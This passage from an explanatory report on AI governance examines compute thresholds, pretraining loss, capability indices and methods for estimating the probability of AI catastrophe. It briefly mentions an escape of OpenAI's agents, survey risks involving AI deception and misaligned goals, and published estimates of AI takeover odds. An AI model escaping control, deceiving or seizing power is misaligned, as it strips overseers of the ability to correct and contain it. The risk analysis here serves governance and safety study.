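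Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies another's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Its duties then cover only the modification. For a model of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^25, so another company could add 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP of training without taking on a provider's duties under this rule. That is nearly twice the amount at which a new model is presumed risky. The Commission had a good reason to be lenient, since thousands of small firms adapt large models for ordinary purposes. But the danger of a modification doesn't depend only on its relative size, because a small amount of training on the right data can remove a model's safeguards.

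The remedies for distillation and expansion are harder to apply. Suppose a company trains a student with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold. With the full tenfold allowance, a regulator would treat it as a model of 6 × 10^25. For expansion, the result depends heavily on the assumed savings. If expansion saved 20 percent, a run of 6 × 10^25 would be equivalent to 7.5 × 10^25 from scratch, but if it saved 76 percent, the equivalent would be 2.5 × 10^26. The regulator's choice of figure would therefore determine whether the run crossed the American threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their savings estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure them. Once a regulator multiplies by such factors, the number of FLOP becomes a rough forecast of capability, which an inspector can't simply check and the company will dispute.

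Inference is the most awkward of the four to measure, because users decide how much to use after training has finished. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference than usual can make up for about 100 times less training. That would be far too expensive for a company answering millions of ordinary questions, but an attacker who needs one good answer might be able to afford it. The extra inference would not show up in any count of training compute.

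### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

AI companies usually keep the size of their training runs secret for competitive reasons, so most public figures for the leading models are outside estimates. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Some of the models below 10^26 FLOP set new performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*). Kaplan attributes this to rapid improvements in algorithms.

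backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which rules out the explanation that Anthropic counted only pretraining. But "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute, replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could well be above 10^26.

Nesov's own correction shows how an outside estimate goes wrong. He had put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each. After the disclosure he changed his guess to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each. Putting both sets of numbers into the formula gives:

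- before: 6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP
- after: 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Neither assumption was absurd, since a parameter count 44 percent too high is a modest error for a secret figure. But when the amount of data is estimated in proportion to the number of parameters, that number enters the calculation twice, so the error is squared. Doubling the data per parameter accounted for the rest of the difference. The new figure is still a guess, adjusted to fit what Anthropic had said.

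Claude models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP meet the European threshold but not those of California or New York. A model below 10^25 would meet none of them, although the European Commission could still designate it. On the day of the disclosure, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 on its own could miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. This recommendation is more credible than most corporate advice on regulation because McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which the company believes train less efficiently.

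The correction also affects risk estimates, and the direction of the error depends on how the analyst used the old figure. Suppose an analyst finds that an existing model gives alarming help with cyberattacks, thinks it took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and recommends a cap at that level. If the model actually took 7.3 × 10^25, the cap would allow a run about four times as large with the same methods. An analyst who instead predicts a model's capabilities from the size of its run would overestimate the danger if the count were too high. Comparisons between models would still hold if every public estimate were too high by the same factor, but Anthropic's disclosure covers only its own. A company or regulator with access to the records should use them, and anyone else should report a range whose top is at least several times its bottom.

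### How many models will cross the thresholds

A regulator also needs to know how many models to expect. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of released models above each threshold by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Estimated number in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
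| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

They began by estimating the total compute that the world would devote to AI. An estimate based on past training runs had it growing 6.3-fold a year, while a separate analysis of chip supply and use put growth at 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, for a combined estimate of about 4.1-fold. They then assumed that 40 percent of this compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to inference, experiments and other uses.

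Finally, Kumar and Manning divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In data on 296 models from 2017 to 2023, total compute was roughly 8 to 13 times as high for each tenfold increase in model size. They assumed that this pattern would continue and that each year's largest run would use between 5 and 50 percent of that year's total. They then drew models at random until they had used up the compute for each size range, and counted how many exceeded the thresholds.

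The forecast does not directly give the number of regulated models. Some models in the forecast will never be available in Europe or the United States, while companies that modify existing models could add to the total. The data also come from a list of notable models, which probably misses many smaller ones.

Published counts allow only a rough comparison. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP and none known above 10^26. The count rose to about 30 by April 2025, a rate of about 30 new models a year. Reaching the median forecast would take an average of about 37 a year from then on, which looks plausible. Bertuzzi's report in April 2026 that tens of models would soon pass the European threshold also suggests it is within reach.

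The forecast for 10^26 now looks more doubtful. It requires an average of about 22 new models above that size a year, and Anthropic, one of the leading developers, has kept most of its 2026 releases below it. The historical data also include outside estimates of training compute. If these were four times too high across the industry, the forecast would be about a year too early, since training compute for leading models has been growing four- to fivefold a year.

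Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, giving a regulator a much steadier workload. But a model could stop being scrutinized just because someone trained a larger one, and the regulator would have to know the size of the largest run in the world.

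## Predicting capability from training compute

Knowing that a run will use 3 × 10^26 FLOP helps a risk assessor only if it narrows down what the model will be able to do. Developers can predict a model's average error on ordinary text quite accurately before training it, but nobody can yet predict with similar accuracy whether the model will be able to break into a power company's network.

### Scaling laws

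After pretraining, developers test how well a model predicts text outside its training data. Its average error is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The tester takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability, does the same for every other token in the text, and averages the results. A model that gave each correct token a 50 percent probability would have a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69.

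Loss falls in a regular way as training compute grows. Researchers call this regularity a scaling law, and they usually write it as a power law:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute the developer used, because text is partly unpredictable. A and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments.

Suppose that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP has a loss of 0.90, and that E is 0.50 and α is 0.05 (all invented numbers). More compute can lower the loss by at most 0.40. Ten times as much compute shrinks this removable part by 11 percent, which brings the loss down to 0.857, and another tenfold increase brings it to 0.818. Halving the removable part would take about a million times as much compute.

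To use the law, a developer trains several small models, fits the constants to their losses, and extends the curve to the size of the planned run. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss this way from runs with no more than a ten-thousandth of its compute. The constants hold only for one combination of methods, training data and test text, so a developer who changes any of these has to refit the constants.

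The practical meaning of a given loss is much less clear. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on how OpenAI trained that model, quotes a remark that test loss "scales predictably" and that lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways".

### From loss to a dangerous ability

A steady fall in loss can go together with a sudden gain on a task that has many steps. Imagine a cyberattack that takes 100 steps and fails if the model gets any of them wrong. If the model has the same chance of success at every step, independently of the others, the results are:

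| Success at each step | Success at the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.003 percent |
| 99 percent | 37 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 90 percent |

An evaluator who tested only the whole attack would see one model that almost always failed, then another that succeeded more than a third of the time. Testing the steps separately would give earlier warning, if the evaluator knew what they were. Real AI agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so they may succeed sooner than this calculation suggests.

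Averaging the loss over all tokens can also hide changes in capability. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on knowing how to carry out a dangerous procedure, and a new model raises the probability of those tokens from 1 to 90 percent. The loss on them falls by 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.000045, which is too little to notice. A model can also reduce its loss by growing more confident about words it already predicted correctly, without learning to do anything new.

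### OpenAI's loss data

Developers have rarely published losses for their leading models, but OpenAI's chief scientist broke with this practice on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly make use of that intelligence. Pachocki wants developers to compare their models by loss and to use the comparison in shared safety standards.

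The test text comes from OpenAI's private codebase, so models can't have learned it from the internet. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68–0.70.

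These differences look small. In terms of probability, the typical chance given to the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37 percent with GPT-3.5 to 47 percent with the model that did new mathematics. Nothing in the scale suggests that anything special should happen at 0.76. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reproduces the comment but still considers loss a good candidate for one of several measures.

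METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, analysed the pretraining losses of 13 models two days after OpenAI published them. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the losses, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

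Starting from 0.76, a model would reach Pachocki's range of 0.68–0.70 in five or six months at the new rate and in roughly three to four years at the old one, so the choice of rate matters a great deal for planning. But the new rate is based on only a handful of models, and several things could have produced it.

Part of the fall was probably later models catching up with GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that OpenAI released in February 2025. GPT-4.5 already had a lower loss than GPT-5.2, which came out more than nine months later. From GPT-4.5, at about 0.876, to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.116 in at most 21 months. That is about 0.07 a year, or three times the old rate instead of seven times.

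Larger runs alone are unlikely to explain even this slower fall. According to *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's convention was that each whole version number meant a hundredfold increase in compute, so half a number would mean about tenfold. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and by about 0.03 between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. If a tenfold increase lowers loss by an amount between those two, a fall of 0.07 a year would require compute to grow at least sevenfold a year, and perhaps closer to a hundredfold, compared with the actual four- to fivefold. This crude calculation suggests that better methods or data caused much of the fall.

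Better data could mean, for example, a larger share of code in the training mix, which Raschka mentions as something developers adjust. A larger share would lower the loss on OpenAI's code without necessarily making the model better at biology or persuasion. If OpenAI's own models wrote part of the test code, it might also be unusually easy for later models to predict.

The shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects this and that OpenAI admits the test set is small, but he doubts that an artefact explains the shape. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so later models could look worse than they were. That might have exaggerated the flat period, but it would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless the method changed again. Losses on other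 kinds of text would help settle the matter, as would the chart Raschka asks for, with training FLOP on the horizontal axis instead of the date.

### Capability indices

Loss describes a model after pretraining. Evaluators use benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to find out what the finished model can do. A single benchmark soon stops being informative because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100 percent. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale.

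The method resembles the one that examination boards use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability θ and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − D))).

A model whose capability θ equals the benchmark's difficulty D should score 50 percent. The expected score is 73 percent when s(θ − D) is 1 and 88 percent when it is 2. A computer then finds the values of s, θ and D that best fit all the published results. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixed it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

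According to Epoch AI, the best models have improved by 14 points a year on this scale since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. This is some evidence from outside OpenAI that progress has sped up, though we can't tell from a rising index whether the gains came from better pretraining or better reinforcement learning.

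The scores are estimates, and some are imprecise. An earlier version of Epoch AI's data put GPT-4's original release at 126, with an interval from 115 to 133, while the interval for the reasoning model o3 was narrower, from 144 to 149. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch AI has since changed its statistical model to get better-justified uncertainty estimates. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research were becoming harder to measure as they grew.

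A more basic weakness for risk assessors is that the index summarises general ability, so two models with a score of 150 may differ widely in their knowledge of viruses. A model's score also can't be measured before its training run starts, so it can inform the decision to start the run only if someone forecasts it.

### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time, and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. However, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan also warned that developers could change the loss figure through their choice of training setup or test format.

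oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, gives the comparisons that Kaplan used. They rely on an index called AECI, whose scores lie close to those of Epoch AI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | 128–130 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 | 130 |
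| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 140 | 142 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in capability, which is about 19 months of progress at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less, and Epoch AI's uncertainty intervals for the two models don't overlap. Ranking these two models by loss would therefore put them in the wrong order of capability.

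Because each company tests on its own code, only the slopes of the Claude and OpenAI loss curves can be compared, not the losses themselves.

All the models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, when OpenAI's pretraining losses barely changed and reinforcement learning produced most of the gains, so the table isn't evidence that pretraining is unimportant. Since early 2026, pretraining and reinforcement learning have been improving together. A better pretrained model is also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, so pretraining loss may still indicate how capable a model could become with enough further training.

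### Reinforcement learning and inference

A run's total FLOP count includes reinforcement learning, so in principle it should predict capability better than loss does. But a FLOP spent on one stage of training can improve performance far more than a FLOP spent on another. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning techniques of 2024 let developers cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, GPT-4.5 cost around $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for later training. With the new techniques, the same performance would have required only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, and a regulator who looked only at the size of the run would wrongly conclude that the second model was much weaker.

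Gains from reinforcement learning are also uneven. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found none in one of them, which it built from a programming benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. This may be because developers had not concentrated on training models for those conditions. The unevenness matters for risk assessment because a developer could raise one dangerous skill quickly while the general index hardly moved.

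Inference compute makes capability even harder to predict from training compute, because the same trained model can do better if it spends longer on each answer. Developers often show this on charts with a logarithmic horizontal axis, which Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* argues many people misread. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain requires multiplying inference compute by the same factor, so each gain takes more additional compute than the last.

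For o1, using about 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, from roughly 20 to 80 percent. Accuracy rose about half as steeply with reinforcement learning compute, so the same gain would take around 10,000 times more of that compute. A model that fails a weapons test with $1 of inference per answer may pass with $100, so a capability forecast should state how much inference it assumes.

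*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) identified this early as a problem for laws that assume AI becomes more capable through more pretraining. The suggestion that pretraining might be reaching its limits now looks wrong, given the losses of 2026. The legal problem remains, because developers can now improve a model through several inputs and choose whichever one the rules don't cover.

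### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Even if every developer used the same mix of inputs, the capability that a given number of FLOP can buy would still rise from year to year. Algorithmic progress is the improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Effective compute combines it with the size of the run:

effective compute = C × g^t

C is the actual training compute, g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year, and t is the number of years since a fixed reference date. If g is 6, company A could delay its 3 × 10^26 FLOP run by a year and get the same capability with 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

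Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers of how a company might estimate g. The company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. It uses the scaling law for its 2025 methods to work out how much compute those methods would have needed to match the 2026 model. If they would have needed 10^26 FLOP, the gain is 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3.

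That answer depends on the scale of the run, because some methods help large runs more than small ones. Suppose the company tries its 2026 methods on a run of only 10^25 FLOP and finds that the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it. At this scale, the gain from the 2026 methods is a factor of 2.5.

Published estimates vary accordingly. For image recognition, the compute needed to match a leading model of 2012 fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Estimates for language model pretraining up to 2023 were about threefold a year. Ho and colleagues put the gain at about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold gains inside AI companies, and suspects that they come from the first of the two calculations above. Part of the disagreement arises because some of these figures cover only pretraining, while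 others cover everything that improves benchmark scores.

The choice of g has large consequences for a compute cap. To hold effective compute constant, a regulator has to divide the cap by g every year:

cap after t years = original cap ÷ g^t

If training becomes six times more efficient each year, a cap of 10^26 FLOP has to fall by a factor of 6^3, or 216, to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP after three years to limit models to the same capability.

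| Yearly gain | Cap after one year | Cap after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^23 |

If the regulator leaves the cap at 10^26 FLOP instead, a run at the limit after three years is equivalent to a run of 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP with the original methods.

As the cap falls, it soon restricts developers whom nobody meant to regulate. At the chip prices and speeds used earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, while a run of 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP costs about $650,000 and would take about 130 H100-type chips 100 days. Many universities and start-ups can afford the smaller run, so the cap would no longer affect only rich companies.

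The calculation may also be too strict. If the newest methods work best in very large runs, a 216-fold gain at the frontier would be smaller in a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and a cap at that level would keep capabilities below their starting level. A smaller divisor could make the cap too loose, since a small developer can train on a stronger model's outputs (distillation) and gain more than the average. A regulator would have to measure the gain every year at the scale of the cap, with help from companies that have a stake in the result.

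### Is compute too unstable a proxy?

Hooker (2024) makes the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker argues that better data, better training techniques and extra inference have changed the relationship between compute and performance so quickly that no fixed threshold can stay appropriate. Researchers also have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can show that 10^25 or 10^26 was the right number to begin with. Harms that clearly grow with model size, such as toxic output and leaks of private data, already appear in models far below either threshold.

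Much of Hooker's evidence consists of small models that beat large ones. Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5 percent as many parameters. These comparisons somewhat overstate how poorly compute predicts capability, because compute also depends on the amount of training data. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. At an estimated six operations per parameter per token, Falcon took about five times as much compute as Llama, although it had more than 22 times as many parameters. A fivefold error is still serious for anyone setting a compute limit.

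Heim and Koessler reply that compute only has to serve as a first filter, with tests to follow. This answers much of Hooker's argument. A filter can work without predicting what each model can do, as long as it picks out a group that contains most of the strongest models of its time, and large runs with current methods still tend to produce those models. If Falcon crosses the threshold, its developer wastes some money on tests. The filter fails when a dangerous model stays below the threshold, and the Claude models under 10^26 FLOP show that this can happen at the frontier. A lower threshold reduces that problem but requires more tests.

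The same reply can't justify a cap, because a cap stops the run before there is a model to test. The regulator has to know roughly what a run of that size would produce with next year's methods, and the evidence from 2026 shows how hard that is. Models with equal losses were 22 points apart, and the plausible rates of algorithmic progress give three-year caps that differ by a factor of 37.

Hooker's proposed remedy would help a threshold more than a cap. It replaces the fixed number with one that adjusts to a percentile of the models released each year, and compute alone with an index of several measures. An index would be harder to evade. But the value at a given percentile rises as the whole industry advances, so a cap set this way would rise with the frontier instead of limiting it.

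A compute cap is easier to defend for a few months than for a few years. Methods change less over a short period, and a developer who knows its own scaling law can predict with some confidence that a run three times larger will have a somewhat lower loss. Limiting the increase in compute keeps the new model closer to ones that people have already tested. If company A's last model took 10^26 FLOP, a temporary cap at that level would prevent its planned run of 3 × 10^26. But if training efficiency improved sixfold a year, the company could match that larger run without exceeding the cap in a little over seven months.

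## Estimating the probability of catastrophe

Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so assessors must estimate the probability in other ways. Some ask people for their judgement. Others divide a possible disaster into parts, such as the number of attackers and their success rate, and estimate each part.

### Asking experts

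Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then change their answers. The researchers ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

Experts needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The researchers invited some, colleagues nominated others, and others volunteered through a public form. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 respondents. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The points an expert assigned to the catastrophic level were their probability of a catastrophe by September 2030, and the published figure is the average across experts.

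Of the 18 risks that the experts put above 10 percent if current practices continued, these are some of the highest:

| Risk | Current practices continue | People take practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5 percent | 12 percent |
| Deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21 percent | 12 percent |
| Concentration of power | 18 percent | 11 percent |
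| AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | About 17 percent | 9 percent |
| Competition between developers or states | 17 percent | 7 percent |

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 figures into one, for example by calculating that 18 independent risks of exactly 10 percent each give an 85 percent chance (1 − 0.9^18) of at least one catastrophe. The risks overlap, so an AI-assisted biological attack could count under two headings, and the researchers never asked for an overall probability. We can infer only that this probability should be at least as high as the largest single figure, 21.5 percent.

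The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. If nine experts say 2 percent and one says 90 percent, the average is about 11 percent, which none of them believes. The surveyed experts differed sharply over how likely the catastrophic outcomes were, especially for dangerous capabilities and misaligned goals, where there are no past cases to base an estimate on.

People who worry about AI are probably more likely to study its risks and to answer a survey about them. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, only 163 completed the survey. The last round also ended before the rapid progress of 2026 and the escape of OpenAI's agents, so the same experts might give different numbers today.

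### Specialists and trained forecasters

Knowing a lot about AI does not make someone good at assigning probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore brought specialists together with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about subjects such as politics and economics. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their answers.

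The AI specialists' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for the superforecasters. Excluding seven participants who answered zero, about one in 20 gave a probability of at least 37 percent, and another one in 20 gave roughly one in a million or less.

In 2023 the institute tried to close the gap by having 22 people, chosen because they disagreed about the danger, work together. The worried group, all specialists, ended with a median estimate of 20 percent for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, ended with 0.12 percent. Given how the participants were chosen, a wide gap was to be expected, but it is discouraging that the first estimate was still more than 160 times the second after long discussion.

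Superforecasters have the better record, but they earned it on questions that were settled within months or a few years. On one of the tournament's short-term questions about AI, they gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 percent. AI systems did it in July 2025. Both groups had expected slower progress, the superforecasters more so, which is a reason to give the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk less weight. However, someone can be wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right that people will keep it under control.

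Studies disagree partly because they define catastrophe differently. In the tournament, it meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. The two groups' median probabilities of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2030 were 0.35 and 0.01 percent. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5 percent probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone over almost the same period, but their definition required only a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

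The wording of a question can considerably change people's probability estimates. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, respondents gave a median probability of 5 percent to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Other respondents, asked about the same outcome resulting from a failure to control AI, gave a median of 10 percent, even though this can't be more likely than AI causing the outcome in any way.

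People who work on AI safety tend to give much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leading figures in the field gave a median estimate of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and half of them answered between 14 and 50 percent. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent.

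Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in November that the chance of an AI takeover in the next year was about 10 percent, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). His estimate rises to nearly 50 percent over three years if AI companies do not take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).

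A steady risk of 10 percent a year would add up to only 27 percent over three years. To reach 50 percent, the chance of a takeover in the second and third years combined would have to be 44 percent if none had happened in the first. Either Christiano expects the danger to grow quickly, or the two figures are based on different assumptions about what the companies will do. A safety team would have to find out which before using them.

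### Building an estimate from scenarios

A scenario model replaces one large judgement with several smaller ones, some of which an assessor can check against data. Malcolm Murray and colleagues set out a method for AI in 2025. The assessor:

1. describes who attacks, whom they attack and how
2. breaks the attack into steps
3. estimates the harm without AI
4. chooses tests that indicate how much a model could help
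5. estimates how that help changes each part of the calculation
6. combines the parts into an overall risk.

Experts estimate a range for each quantity. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to show how uncertain the result is.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, applied the method to cyberattacks and biological weapons. For each type of attack they use the formula

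expected yearly harm = N × P × H,

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and H is the average harm from a success. The harm due to AI is the result with AI minus the result without it.

The assessor calculates P from the steps of the attack, multiplying their probabilities if every step is necessary. If the attacker has alternatives, the assessor multiplies the probabilities that each one fails and subtracts the result from 1. For example, if an intruder has a 30 percent chance of getting in through a deceptive email and a 20 percent chance through a software flaw, the overall chance of getting in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44 percent.

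The test scores also enter through P. Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that the best models had not yet mastered, that outsiders could repeat, and that resembled a real attack. They rejected Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, because models already scored about 93 percent. They chose a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to compromise. No model had completed all 32 before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April, did so in 2 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released the same month, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in an early evaluation and 6 of 10 in a later one.

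### One cyber example

One line of their model covers criminals who take over a large company's network and demand a ransom. It assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, of which half succeed at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. Public access to a model like Mythos Preview then adds 10 percent more attempts, and 60 percent of these succeed:

50,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

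The 60 percent comes from 6 successes in 10 attempts in the later evaluation. With so few attempts, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from 26 to 88 percent, so chance alone could put the answer between about $5 billion and $18 billion. A simulated network is also an imperfect guide to real ones.

Anterola and colleagues also estimated the probability by multiplying estimates for each phase of an attack, from getting in to collecting the money. They got 8.4 percent, about a seventh of the test result, which would reduce the extra harm to $1.7 billion. The phase estimates come from a study of attacks on smaller firms, where different steps are the hardest. Anterola and colleagues do not resolve the gap between the two probabilities.

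The calculation also assumes that only the newcomers use AI, not existing criminals. If the model raised the success rate of the original 50,000 attempts from 50 to 60 percent, it would add another $20 billion, for a total of $32 billion. Reasonable changes to two assumptions produce estimates from $1.7 billion to $32 billion.

The extra harm across all ten types of attack in the model totals $67.9 billion a year. Nearly three quarters of it comes from common crimes such as deceptive emails and simple malware. Anterola and colleagues expect defences to be strongest against those crimes, but they did not subtract anything for defenders' use of AI. They started from a published estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divided this total among the ten types by judgement, so the figure for each type is not separate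 evidence.

Who can use the model matters more than any of this. Anterola and colleagues estimate the extra harm at about $136 billion if anyone can download the model, and at less than $10 million if only its developer uses it. They guessed the inputs to these estimates, and say that an auditor would have to measure how well real safeguards keep criminals out.

Their main conclusion is that public access to such a model would cause more than $1 billion of extra harm a year. This holds throughout the range for global cybercrime. But average yearly harm can be high without any single disaster, and California's definition of catastrophe requires more than $1 billion in damage from one incident. In their risk model, only attacks on critical infrastructure and on a whole country's systems cost that much on average. Multiplying out the numbers for these attacks gives 0.0026 extra successes a year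 due to AI. If each caused exactly the average damage, the added probability of a catastrophe would be about 0.26 percent a year.

### Why the biology estimate had no number

Anterola and colleagues could not produce a similar figure for biological weapons. Cybercrime has left records of attempts, successes and losses, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that all three parts of the formula are hypothetical, and nobody can check a prediction against past events.

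The available tests also measure the wrong things. A biological attack involves planning, obtaining material, laboratory work and delivery. AI helps most with planning, where models already score near the top of existing tests, but the physical stages and the practical skills they require are harder obstacles. If a novice already has a 50 percent chance of planning an attack correctly, perfect help with the plan could at most double the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

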